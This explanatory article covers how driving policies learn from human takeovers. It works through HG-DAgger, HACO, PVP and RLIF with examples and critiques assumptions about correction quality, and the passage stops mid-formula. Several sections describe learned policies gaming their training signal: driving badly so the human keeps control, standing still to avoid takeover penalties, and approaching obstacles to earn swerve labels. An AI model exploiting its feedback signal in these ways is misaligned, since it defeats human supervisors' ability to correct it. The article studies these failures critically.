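# How reinforcement-learning driving policies go wrong by over-trusting human corrections

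## How a driving policy learns from human takeovers

A driving policy is a trained function that maps what a car observes to steering and speed, or to a planned path. Cars with such policies already drive on public roads while a supervising driver watches from the driver's seat, ready to take control at any time. Taking control is called a takeover, also known as an intervention or a disengagement in research papers. What the driver does after taking control is called the correction.

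A takeover often marks a situation that the policy handled badly, and the correction shows what a person did instead. Developers therefore use takeovers to train driving policies, either while the car is moving or afterwards from logs. But supervising drivers sometimes brake too late, take the wheel for reasons unrelated to the policy's driving, or miss an error altogether. If the training doesn't account for this and treats every takeover as correct, the policy can learn the drivers' mistakes along with their skill.

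### States, actions and Q-values

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. The driving task in *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, is a convenient example. A car on a one-way, two-lane road has to weave between stationary cars roughly 30 metres apart without leaving the road.

The state is the situation at one moment. In this task it consists of the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, the distances to the edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. The action is a steering angle and a speed. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s.

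A reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step. Kelly and colleagues did not need one, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that every second of progress earns 1 point and a collision costs 100. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times its face value. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the learner expects if the car takes this action now and follows the policy afterwards:

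Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ = 0.9 and a stationary car is three seconds ahead in the same lane, changing lanes now, with a clear road after that, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Stopping for five seconds and then going round the car is worth about 5.9. Driving straight on earns 2.71 points before the crash and then loses 72.9, for a Q-value of about −70. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore changes lanes.

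The learner has to estimate these values from experience, usually by temporal-difference learning. Each time the car takes action a in state s, earns reward r and reaches the next state s′, the learner shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action. Because this target contains another estimate, an error about one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

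An on-policy learner uses only data from the current version of its policy and discards that data once the policy changes. An off-policy learner can also use data from another source, such as a human or an older version of the policy. This makes it suited to takeovers, where a human chooses some of the actions. It stores its experience in a replay buffer, where each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and it draws random batches of these records for its updates. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies in a simulator and on an unmanned ground vehicle, using one buffer for the policy's own driving and another for the human's.

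They also trained without a reward function, as did Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. This avoids the difficulty of writing a good reward for driving, but it makes the quality of the human data more important, because the driver's behavior is the learner's only evidence of what good driving is. With a reward function, a collision would also lower the Q-value of the bad action that led to it, regardless of who was steering.

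### One takeover, step by step

Suppose that the policy in the example stays in its lane while the obstacle comes closer.

At this stage the policy is in control. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) describes how this works in production cars in China. Ten times a second, the policy generates 32 candidate paths for the next six seconds and ranks them. The car follows the top-ranked path until the next plan arrives. The log contains the sensor data and the policy's outputs. The last seconds before the driver steps in are called the pre-takeover window. If the policy made an error, it is probably in this window, but the log doesn't mark when it began.

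In the test car that Kelly and colleagues used, the driver could take control just by turning the steering wheel. At that moment they logged the policy's "doubt", a measure of how much the outputs of several neural networks trained for the same task disagreed. In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA and logged whether the human issued a high-level command or operated the controls directly.

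During the correction, the human controls the car, but the policy can keep computing actions in the background. Shi and colleagues therefore stored the state, the human's action and the action the policy would have taken at each moment. In one recorded frame, the policy's steering value was −0.16 and the human's was −0.34. A step counts as an override if the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. The car never carries out the policy's choice at such a step, so no one can tell from the log whether it would have ended badly.

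Finally, the driver hands back control, which in Kelly's car means pressing a button. For each takeover, the production cars save one continuous minute of data, from 30 seconds before it to 30 seconds after, with sensor data, policy outputs and the human's driving on the same clock. Researchers outside the car industry can get similar data from the public dataset of takeovers released with *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which includes front-view video clips, vehicle and perception signals, and details of each event.

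Cai and colleagues put the exchange into a formula. Let π_n be the driving policy (n for "novice") and π_h the human's way of driving. Let I(s, a) equal 1 if the driver rejects action a in state s, and 0 if the driver accepts it. The car executes the policy's action where the human accepts it and the human's action where not. The resulting mixture is the behavior policy π_b:

π_b(a | s) = π_n(a | s) · (1 − I(s, a)) + π_h(a | s) · G(s)

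G(s) = ∫ I(s, a′) π_n(a′ | s) da′

G(s) is the probability that the policy picks an action the driver rejects. In the example, suppose the policy changes lanes with probability 0.8 and drives straight on with probability 0.2. The driver rejects only driving straight on, and always brakes after a takeover. Then G(s) is 0.2, and the car changes lanes 80% of the time, brakes 20% of the time and never hits the obstacle. Without the driver, the policy would never brake and would crash 20% of the time. The training data therefore covers different situations from those the policy meets when it drives alone, a mismatch known as distribution shift.

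In the formula, the driver judges each action before the car carries it out. But a real driver sees only how the car moves, so by the time of a takeover the car has usually executed some of the actions the driver objects to. Cai and colleagues narrowed this gap by showing the policy's predicted path on a screen, so that the human could step in before the car followed it.

### DAgger and HG-DAgger

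The simplest way to learn from a human driver is behavioral cloning, in which the policy is trained on recordings of a person driving to output the same action in the same state. Its weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the car slightly away from where people drive, and because the policy has no examples there, its next mistake is larger.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses this by collecting an expert's answers in the situations that the learner itself gets into. It works as follows:

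1. Train a first policy by behavioral cloning.
2. Let the car drive under a mixture of expert and policy. At each step a weighted coin toss executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action with probability 1 − β.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state the car visits, including those where the policy was in control.
4. Add these labels to the dataset, retrain the policy on all of it, lower β and return to step 2.

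In their experiments, Kelly and colleagues started β, the probability of using the expert's action, at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round. In the fifth and last round, the expert's action was still used about 44% of the time.

DAgger has theoretical performance guarantees, but it is awkward for a human expert to use. If β is 0, the expert turns a wheel that has no effect on the car. If β is between 0 and 1, the wheel works only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. Kelly and colleagues argue that people change how they steer in response, and they compare this to the oscillations that pilots can cause by overcorrecting an aircraft. The labels then no longer show how the expert normally drives.

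Their alternative, HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), replaces the coin toss with the expert's own decision:

1. Train a first policy by behavioral cloning.
2. Let the policy drive until the expert sees that the car has entered an unsafe situation.
3. The expert takes over, steers the car back to safety without interference and hands control back.
4. Record labels only while the expert is in control. Add them to the dataset, retrain and return to step 2.

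Formally, the expert has a "permitted set" of states, those the expert considers safe. A gating function g(x) equals 0 inside this set and 1 outside it, and the car follows

π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

The expert's judgment alone defines the permitted set. If the expert is comfortable following other cars too closely, then doing so is "safe", and no label will correct it. In addition, the expert responds to the full state x, while the policy receives only an observation o. The expert may brake for something that is missing from the policy's inputs, and the training data then pairs the braking with an observation that contains no reason to brake.

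Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioral cloning in simulation and on a real car with simulated obstacles. Each method began with 10,000 labels from the expert and added 2,000 in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger needed fewer in the final round because the policy by then mostly avoided danger. HG-DAgger learned more from the same number of labels than the other two methods, trained more stably and drove more like a human. However, the conditions were favorable because the obstacles never moved, the expert's only job was to watch for errors, and a separate safety driver monitored the real car. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method wherever the human cannot quickly recognize and react to danger.

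Methods based on DAgger are still in use. *TakeAD* (2025) combines DAgger with a second training stage that teaches the policy to prefer the expert's behavior, and *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses it to further train policies in CARLA.

### Other uses of takeover data

A learner can give the human's action a high value instead of copying it. Li and colleagues set the value of the human's action to +1 and the value of the policy action it replaced to −1. Temporal-difference learning then spreads these "proxy values" to situations without a takeover.

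A takeover can also serve as a penalty, so the policy learns to avoid whatever leads drivers to step in. Cai and colleagues list several methods that use costs or values to make takeovers rarer, and Ren and colleagues cite robotics work that derives rewards from interventions.

A third use is offline retraining, in which a developer gathers logs from many cars and updates the policy later, without a driver taking part. Ren and colleagues did this with 11,162 takeovers, which supplied about four million usable frames.

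### What carmakers have documented

Ren and colleagues give the most explicit account of a production fleet whose takeovers are used in training. One corresponding author lists an address at the Chinese carmaker Changan. The data came from drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeover logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Ren and colleagues tested the retrained policy in scenes reconstructed from real drives.

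Xiaomi's car division, Xiaomi EV, has also co-authored research on takeovers, but without human drivers. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in CARLA under a simulated supervisor that takes over by fixed rules. They used a program instead of a human to get consistent, optimal behavior, which removes the imperfections that make human takeovers difficult to use.

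Other companies are less specific about how they use takeovers. Volvo Cars (2025) describes turning incident data from its new cars, including emergency braking and manual intervention, into three-dimensional virtual scenes that help it develop safety software. This uses the takeover to identify an interesting event, which is a weaker use than treating the driver's response as the right answer. Haq (2026), of General Motors, writes in *Building the driver of the future* that unusual events from supervised road tests feed back into the driving model, but does not mention takeovers. Snyder (2026) writes in *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* that the company's reinforcement learning takes place in simulation. A policy practices in a simplified traffic world and then teaches the model intended for the car, so its rewards do not depend on a supervising driver. At its Autonomy & AI Day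 in December 2025, Rivian presented a system that uploads pre-tagged events from customers' cars to train its driving model, also with some reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how Tesla uses takeovers in training. Tesla's *Article 39* page, part of its application for European approval, describes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Release notes from May 2026, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*, mention an upgrade to the reinforcement-learning stage of training but don't specify which data it uses. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, since spring 2026 Tesla has asked drivers to explain their takeovers. A prompt stays on the screen after each takeover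 until the driver chooses Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or records a voice note. Electrek plausibly infers that the answers serve as a training signal, but this is its own reading, not a statement by Tesla.

### Four assumptions behind "ground truth"

Training on takeovers at face value rests on four assumptions, which the later sections test.

Shi and colleagues assume that the human's action is good. They call human intervention an "authoritative supervisory signal" and label each recorded correction as the optimal action, although their drivers steered with a keyboard. A policy trained to reproduce such actions can outperform the driver only by averaging out some of the noise in them.

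A policy that copies a human correction learns when to act as well as how, so the correction has to come at the right time. If the driver waited until the last second to brake, the recording shows late braking, and the calm seconds before it look like normal driving.

Gao and colleagues treat any takeover as a sign that the policy failed. This is reasonable in their simulator, where a program takes over only under set conditions, such as a predicted collision within one second. People are less predictable, and in *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for excluding some robotaxi takeovers because a driver "may casually intervene for a while". Asking drivers for a reason does not fully solve this. Some Tesla owners told Electrek that they tap a random option to clear the screen.

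The assumption that the car is driving well whenever the supervising driver doesn't take over is the easiest to overlook, because it concerns the hours in which nothing happens. The behavior-policy formula counts every action the driver doesn't override as accepted. Ren and colleagues are careful about the seconds before a takeover, but they still use the policy's ordinary driving as a training target. If the driver doesn't take over, the record is the same whether they watched closely and saw nothing wrong or were looking elsewhere while the car drifted towards a cyclist.

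## Copying the driver's corrective action

The assumption that the human's action is good matters most for methods that use this action as the training target.

### Plain imitation

Behavioral cloning adjusts the policy to make a number called the loss as small as possible. If the driver performed the action a_h in the state s, the usual loss is

loss = −log π(a_h | s)

averaged over the recorded steps. If the policy gives the driver's lane change a probability of 0.1, the loss for that step is 2.3. At a probability of 0.8 it is only 0.22.

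A common loss for steering angles is the squared difference between the policy's angle and the driver's, which pulls the policy towards an average. On a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), if two drivers pass the same stationary car with 0.3 and 0.8, the policy with the smallest loss steers 0.55. If half the drivers pass on the left with −0.5 and half on the right with 0.5, the policy with the smallest loss steers 0, straight into the car.

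Cloning also works poorly with small datasets. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) recorded an hour of simulator driving by a person who reached the destination in 98% of episodes. A policy cloned from the recording reached it in 1%.

Plain imitation also ignores the actions that the driver rejected and the policy's own driving between takeovers. The methods described below use both.

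### Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO)

Li and colleagues developed HACO for driving in the simulator MetaDrive, where a car has to reach its destination past traffic, cones and warning triangles. The supervisor holds a real steering wheel and takes over by pressing a paddle beside it. HACO works as follows:

1. At each override, the replay buffer stores both the policy's action a_n and the human's action a_h.
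2. For each override, the learner minimizes Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h). This raises the Q-value of the human's action and lowers that of the policy's.
3. For all steps, the learner makes the temporal-difference update without a reward. The target is just the discounted value of the next step, plus a bonus that keeps the policy trying varied actions.
4. At the first step of each takeover, the learner charges the policy a cost, C = 1 − cos(a_n, a_h), which is large if the two actions point in different directions. A second Q-value, Q_int, estimates the total of such costs in the future.
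5. The policy shifts towards actions with a high Q − Q_int.

The cost is meant to stop the policy from raising its score by making the human take over all the time, which would otherwise work because the highest labels go to actions that a human performs. When Li and colleagues removed the cost, the car drove straight at the edge of the road and never reached a destination in testing. When they applied a flat cost of 1 to every takeover, the car never left its starting point. They suspect that people often step in slightly after the mistake, so a flat cost can punish an action that was already right.

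The cosine reduces this problem, but it compares only the direction of two actions, not their size. Each action is a pair (steering, acceleration). If the policy chooses (0.1, 0.5) and the human chooses (0.1, −0.5), the cost is 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. But if the policy brakes gently with (0, −0.2) and the human slams on the brakes with (0, −1), the cost is zero.

HACO trained a driving policy for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and a human controlled the car for 8,316 of those steps. The policy then succeeded in 83% of episodes in new scenes. In a single run where the supervisor stepped in less often and drove for longer each time, the policy succeeded in only 40%.

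### Proxy Value Propagation (PVP)

Step 2 of HACO has no natural stopping point, since the learner can always make the gap between the two Q-values larger. PVP, first presented in 2023, gives both of them a fixed target. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use the labels mentioned earlier, +1 for the human's action and −1 for the overridden one. The loss has two parts:

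label loss = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

temporal-difference loss = (Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²

The learner computes the label loss only for overrides and the temporal-difference loss for all steps. Multiplying out the label loss gives 2(Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)) + Q(s, a_n)² + Q(s, a_h)² + 2. The first term is twice HACO's objective, and the squared terms keep the Q-values from growing without limit.

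This limit matters because people take extreme actions. Participants using a gamepad tended to push the stick all the way, and HACO's success rate was 0%, compared with 14% with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel. PVP's success rates were 92% with the gamepad, 86% with the keyboard and 81% with the steering wheel. Only PVP's keyboard figure comes from repeated runs, and all the figures are for the best version of the policy saved during training.

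A temporal-difference method can't simply give the human's action a reward of +1 and the overridden action a reward of −1, because its update depends on what happened after an action, and the car never carried out the overridden one. With only the +1 rewards, the policy again learned to drive badly so that the human would stay in control.

PVP also draws equal numbers of steps from the human's driving and the policy's. Otherwise the policy's many ordinary steps would swamp short but important corrections, such as pressing the accelerator at the start of a trip.

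### A numerical example

Suppose the policy drives towards a stationary car with its steering at 0, and at the last moment the supervisor takes over and steers 0.8. Both Q-values start at 0, so the label loss is (0 − 1)² + (0 + 1)² = 2. One gradient step of size 0.1 moves the value of the human's action to 0.2 and the value of driving straight to −0.2, and the loss falls to 1.28. If nothing else changes the values, repeated steps bring them close to +1 and −1.

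Temporal-difference updates then carry the +1 back to earlier steps. Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, and MetaDrive runs at ten steps per second. The target is therefore 0.99 one step before the takeover, about 0.90 one second before it (0.99¹⁰), and about 0.74 three seconds before it (0.99³⁰).

These high values belong to the policy's own actions during the approach, including those that brought the car too close to the obstacle. The formula uses the value of the best-rated next action, which is the swerve. For continuous steering, PVP builds on TD3, an algorithm that uses the value of the policy's own next action instead. As long as the policy would drive straight at the critical moment, the approach gets a target near −0.99. Once the policy has learned to swerve, the target becomes +0.99, so driving up to the obstacle and swerving at the last moment is rated as a good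 plan.

Without this spreading the method barely works. When Peng and colleagues switched off the temporal-difference loss, test success fell from 86% to 22%.

### The same label for a skilled and a panicked correction

If a calmer supervisor had steered 0.3 in the same situation, that action would also have received +1, so the learner would not learn to prefer it to the swerve. Even if the swerve ends in a collision, no reward lowers the swerve's value.

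Peng and colleagues name this as a limitation. They assume that the human always demonstrates desired actions, and suggest adding a cost for bad demonstrations where the assumption fails. They did not test how much bad corrections harm the learned policy, but they did derive a limit on unwanted actions during training:

discounted number of unwanted actions ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the human's error rate while in control, κ is the rate at which the human lets an unwanted action pass, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. With γ = 0.99, κ = 1% and ψ = 37%, the share in PVP's keyboard experiment, the limit is 2.85 when ε is 5% and 8.4 when ε is 20%. The formula applies only while the human is supervising, and a policy that has learned the human's errors will repeat them afterwards.

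Copying even good corrections limits how well a policy can drive. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, write that imitation is unlikely to outperform its source. HACO and PVP have a similar limit, because no action can earn a better label than the human's. In HACO's experiments, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with a hand-written reward scored 387 points per test episode, more than the human's 358 and HACO's 349. It reached the destination less often than the human (82% against 98%), so the points are an imperfect measure of good driving. But the scores show that a learner with a reward can outperform its supervisor on whatever the reward measures.

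### How well people drive after taking over

None of the experiments described here had a separate score for the first second or two of a correction, when a startled driver would probably do worst. They do contain some evidence on the steering and braking that the policies learned from.

Braking is the clearest case. HACO's supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing it down, and the trained policies drove slowly and often yielded unnecessarily at intersections. The braking was reasonable in each emergency, but a policy that learns largely from rescues learns to brake in ordinary driving too.

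During PVP's 40,000 training steps, the car crashed 12 times when the supervisor used a steering wheel, 21 times with a gamepad and about 77 times with a keyboard. These counts are only a rough measure of the supervisor's control, since they also include crashes that happened while the policy was driving. The policy trained with the steering wheel had the lowest test success of the three, so safer training did not produce a better policy here.

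The policy also affects how well the human can respond. Participants reported that policies with random variation in their actions swung back and forth, which made it hard to react when the car suddenly headed for the roadside. In CARLA, adding this randomness to PVP cut the success rate from 73% to 20%, even though the humans supplied nearly twice as many corrective steps.

### The Nanyang guidance study

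The most direct evidence on the supervisor's skill comes from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) recruited 40 people for driving-simulator experiments. The car had to overtake three vehicles on a two-lane road, sometimes with pedestrians crossing. Participants could only steer, so the study doesn't cover braking. A takeover began when they turned the wheel by more than five degrees and ended when the wheel had stayed still for 0.2 seconds.

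Unlike HACO and PVP, the method has a hand-written reward for avoiding collisions and steering smoothly, and it gives more weight to a human action if the learner estimates that the action is better than the policy's own.

One experiment compared ten people who had practiced on the simulator for an hour with ten who had not practiced. While participants were guiding the car, the average reward was −0.03 for the practiced group and −0.46 for the others (higher is better). Over the whole training session, the averages were −0.21 and −0.48. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.11) and concluded that the method does not require any particular proficiency. That conclusion is too strong, because the overall gap is larger than the standard deviation within either group, and a test on ten people per group can easily miss a real difference. They also found no significant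 difference between participants with and without a driving license, but there were only five of each.

Wu and colleagues also compared continuous with intermittent guidance. The ten practiced participants supervised either all of the training or 30 of every 100 episodes. They controlled 25% of the steps with continuous guidance and 15% with intermittent guidance. The policy's rewards did not differ significantly, and participants found intermittent guidance less tiring. Developers may therefore not need constant supervision, at least in a simulator where crashes are harmless.

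Plain copying's most worrying results came from tests in new traffic situations. The full method succeeded in every test, and reinforcement learning without human guidance succeeded in 84.6%. A version that copied human actions with a fixed weight succeeded in only 65.3%, even though it had earned about 10% more reward than the unguided version by the end of training. Wu and colleagues suggest that undesirable human actions made the policy less robust, although the people who supplied the corrections all had driving licenses and had practiced beforehand. The percentages are consistent with as few as 26 test runs, in which case the gap between copying and no guidance is five runs.

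### HAIM-DRL, PVP4Real and a real car

HAIM-DRL extends HACO with a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. At each step it predicts how the policy's action will change the speed of the following vehicles. The method relied on a single supervisor with seven years of driving experience, and Huang and colleagues required that this person fail no more than once. Its success rate in new scenes was 85%, compared with 83% for HACO in the same study, a difference within the variation between runs. In an episode chosen for illustration, HACO's car stopped three times and HAIM-DRL's only once, at a roundabout where it had to give way. The penalty seems to counteract the braking habit, but the designers wrote it themselves, and it does not measure whether a correction was good.

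In 2025, two teams tested PVP outside the simulator. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, combined it with the cloning loss in a method called PVP4Real. They state that they assume human actions are optimal. A wheeled delivery robot learned to move along a corridor with obstacles and people after about seven minutes of supervised driving, in a session of no more than 15 minutes. In 20 trials per task, it avoided static obstacles 85% of the time and moving people 90% of the time. With plain cloning from a similar amount of human data, the rates were 50% and 45%. The robot was far slower and lighter than a car, so a clumsy correction did little harm.

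Li and colleagues at Tianjin University, a different team from HACO's, used a real vehicle on campus roads. Their version of PVP learns a distribution of values for each action, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single Q-value. This distribution can represent uncertainty about what will happen on the road, but not doubt about the driver, because the label for a human action is still exactly +1.

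In MetaDrive, this version succeeded in 83% of test episodes and PVP in 80%, a difference within the variation between runs. Crashes per test episode fell more clearly, from 0.65 to 0.31. The real vehicle trained for 100,000 steps, or about 2.8 hours at ten steps per second. For the first 10,000 steps it moved almost at random and the supervisor took over constantly. Takeovers then became rarer, rose again at around 50,000 steps when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles appeared, and stopped by about 80,000 steps. The vehicle also drove a route it had not trained on, where it passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy intersection. Li and colleagues give no success rate for these drives and did not compare supervisors of different skill.

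### The case for copying, and its limits with ordinary drivers

One practical advantage of copying is speed. HACO needed 30,000 steps to reach a success rate that standard reinforcement learning reached after a million, and PVP learned a driving task in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* in 16 minutes.

Another advantage is that nobody has to write a reward function. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which 89% of expert practitioners considered their own reward functions suboptimal. When Peng and colleagues added the MetaDrive simulator's reward to PVP, which learns from human corrections, success fell from 86% to 76% in a single run.

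Training was also safer, though the usual comparison of total crashes overstates the benefit. HACO's car had about 30 crashes during training, against roughly 2,770 for the best unguided algorithm, but the unguided algorithm trained for 33 times as many steps. Per thousand steps, the figures are about 1.0 and 2.8. When the human used a keyboard, PVP had about 1.9 crashes per thousand steps, slightly more than the 1.7 of the unguided algorithm it builds on. Much of the reduction in total crashes therefore comes from shorter training. These rates slightly favor the unguided car, because it had more driving experience for most of its million steps.

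These advantages come from experiments with selected supervisors. PVP's five participants were licensed students who had each completed at least ten successful practice episodes. The supervisor in PVP4Real's simulator tests was a program that reached its destination about 80% of the time and crashed in about 10% of episodes. The policy learned well from it, so a supervisor doesn't have to be perfect, but the experiment tested only one level of skill, and a program can't be startled as a human driver can.

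These methods should still learn quickly and without a designed reward when ordinary drivers supervise them, because neither advantage depends on who is driving. Safety depends directly on the supervisor, as the terms ε and κ in PVP's formula show, and so does the quality of the policy. HG-DAgger gets worse with weaker experts, as the next section describes, but none of the studies of HACO, PVP and their successors ran a comparable test with people. The Nanyang study included unpracticed and unlicensed drivers, but its learner had a reward and could discount their poor actions. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to learn from a wider range of drivers without relying on perfect experts.

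## Learning from whether the driver took over

A driver who brakes clumsily may still have been right to take over. Some methods therefore ignore the driver's actions and learn only from whether the driver took over. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. In their example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, but the policy should have learned to avoid getting into that situation.

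### RLIF

RLIF is short for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback". It works as follows:

1. The policy acts until the supervisor takes over. The supervisor may keep control for a few steps before handing back.
2. The last step before the takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, including the steps under human control.
3. All steps go into the replay buffer, usually alongside some earlier demonstrations.
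4. An off-policy algorithm updates the Q-values and the policy, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the policy drives towards a stationary car and the driver takes over at the last moment. The final step gets a value of −1, which temporal-difference learning spreads back over the approach. If the policy changes lanes three seconds earlier, no takeover follows and the value is 0, so the policy learns to change lanes. PVP can instead teach the policy to keep driving towards the stationary car, because the +1 it assigns to the driver's swerve can spread back in the same way.

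The swerve itself still gets a reward of 0, the highest possible in this scheme, so a clumsy correction is not penalized. This matters less than in PVP, because the policy gains nothing by getting into a position where it has to swerve.

An earlier method, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), used takeovers in a similar way on real sidewalks. It trained a neural network to predict, from a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands, how likely a human was to take over from a small wheeled robot. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk of a takeover. The data covered 17.4 km and included 1,926 takeovers, or about one every nine metres. The robot navigated better with this method than with behavioral cloning or an earlier reinforcement-learning method. Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot that avoids takeovers also does its job.

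### What the bounds prove

Luo and colleagues derive upper bounds on the suboptimality gap, the difference in expected reward between the best possible policy and the learned one. They separate the human's skill from the human's judgment. V_exp is the expected reward of someone who always acts as the human does in corrections, V_ref is that of the reference policy by which the human judges the driving, and V* is that of the best policy:

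RLIF's gap ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

DAgger's gap ≤ V* − V_exp + δε / (1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse an action has to be before the human objects. The disagreement rate ε is how often the learned policy chooses a different action from the human. For RLIF, ε is either that rate or the rate at which the learned policy differs from the reference policy, whichever is higher.

Suppose the best policy is worth 10, the reference policy 9 and the human's own driving 6. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. RLIF's gap is then at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and DAgger's is at most 4 + 0.5 = 4.5.

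The two upper bounds don't support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. They only limit how bad each method's result can be, so they would also allow a gap of 1.5 for RLIF and 1 for DAgger. Apart from a sign error, both methods reach their bounds in the paper's toy problem, but this ranks them only in that problem.

The example also conflicts with the proof. The proof assumes that neither the human's own driving nor the reference policy would prompt a takeover, so the learned policy must be within 0.5 of both. The human's driving and the reference policy can therefore differ by at most 1, but the example's values, 9 and 6, differ by 3. If the assumptions hold, RLIF's bound is at most 1 better than DAgger's with these settings. The theory thus gives little support in the case that motivates the method, a driver with good judgment but poor skill.

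### Results on simulated robots

The experiments give better support, although none of them involved driving. In simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with an "expert" policy, which supplied the corrections, and a separate Q-function, which determined when they were necessary. If the expert's action had a clearly higher Q-value than the learner's, the simulated supervisor took over with 95% probability, and otherwise with 5% probability.

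In one task, a robot hand had to rotate a pen to a target position. The experts performed at about 90%, 40% and 10% of the level of a reference expert.

| Success rate on the pen task (%) | 90% expert | 40% expert | 10% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF, takeovers by judgment | 88 | 81 | 64 |
| HG-DAgger | 73 | 60 | 29 |
| RLIF, takeovers at random moments | 43 | 34 | 28 |

RLIF's performance dropped much less than HG-DAgger's as the corrections got worse. However, the comparison favors RLIF because HG-DAgger's supervisor took over whenever the learner's action differed too much from the expert's. With a weak expert, HG-DAgger therefore got bad corrections at badly chosen moments, while RLIF still had a good judge of when to take over.

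When takeovers came at random moments, RLIF did worse than behavioral cloning, which scored 54%. The timing of takeovers mattered less for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where RLIF scored 75 to 104 with random takeovers and 108 to 109 with well-judged ones (100 matches the reference expert). In both tasks the replay buffer started with 50 expert demonstrations, so the policy had more than the takeovers to learn from.

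In another experiment, Luo and colleagues varied the quality of the judge. These are the scores of a simulated walking robot, on the same scale as for the hopping robot:

| Score of the walking robot | Strong expert | Weak expert |
|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 109 | 103 |
| Poor judge | 79 | 34 |

The expert's skill hardly mattered when the judge was good, but with a poor judge even a strong expert produced unreliable results, averaging 79 with a standard deviation of 50. RLIF therefore still depends on the human, but for judging when to act rather than for choosing the right action.

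A real person's judgment was good enough to teach a robot arm two tasks. The arm took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg and then succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 attempts. But each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so the operator had little time to lose concentration.

### The car that stands still

A policy that learns only from takeovers gets no reward for making progress. Suppose it needs a takeover on average once every 100 seconds of driving, and each takeover carries a penalty of 1. At ten steps per second, the expected penalty is 0.001 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of driving is −0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = −0.1. A car that stands still in its lane and never prompts a takeover has a value of 0, so the policy learns to stand still.

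Standing still stops being the better choice only if drivers also take over when the car is needlessly slow, and do so soon enough. If the driver takes over after ten seconds, the discounted penalty is about 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰), and driving is better. After 30 seconds, the penalty is only about 0.05 (0.99³⁰⁰), and standing still is better again. This may also be why HACO's car never left its starting point under a flat takeover penalty, although its developers suspected that late takeovers were the cause.

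The simplest solution is to reward progress as well. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, when they taught a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was forward speed and a takeover ended the episode, so the total reward corresponded to the distance travelled before a takeover, and the car earned nothing by standing still. Kendall and colleagues point out that such a car might still avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK.

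A designer can also penalize stopping directly. The reward in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) favors speeds near 15 metres per second and treats "dangerous stoppage" as an accident, like a collision. The sidewalk robot avoided the problem because it could choose only its direction, not whether to stop. In all three cases the designers added something that takeovers alone did not provide, so they gave up part of the advantage of not having to write a reward.

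### Adding a takeover penalty to an existing reward

An extra penalty for takeovers could distort a reward function that is already good. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), the Nanyang group from the guidance study, tried to rule this out with a theorem in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*. They subtract 10 points at the first step of each takeover, the same as for a collision. The theorem states that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the human is certain to take over whenever the next state would be unacceptable.

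The proof uses an older result about "potential-based" rewards. A designer can choose any function Φ of the state and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

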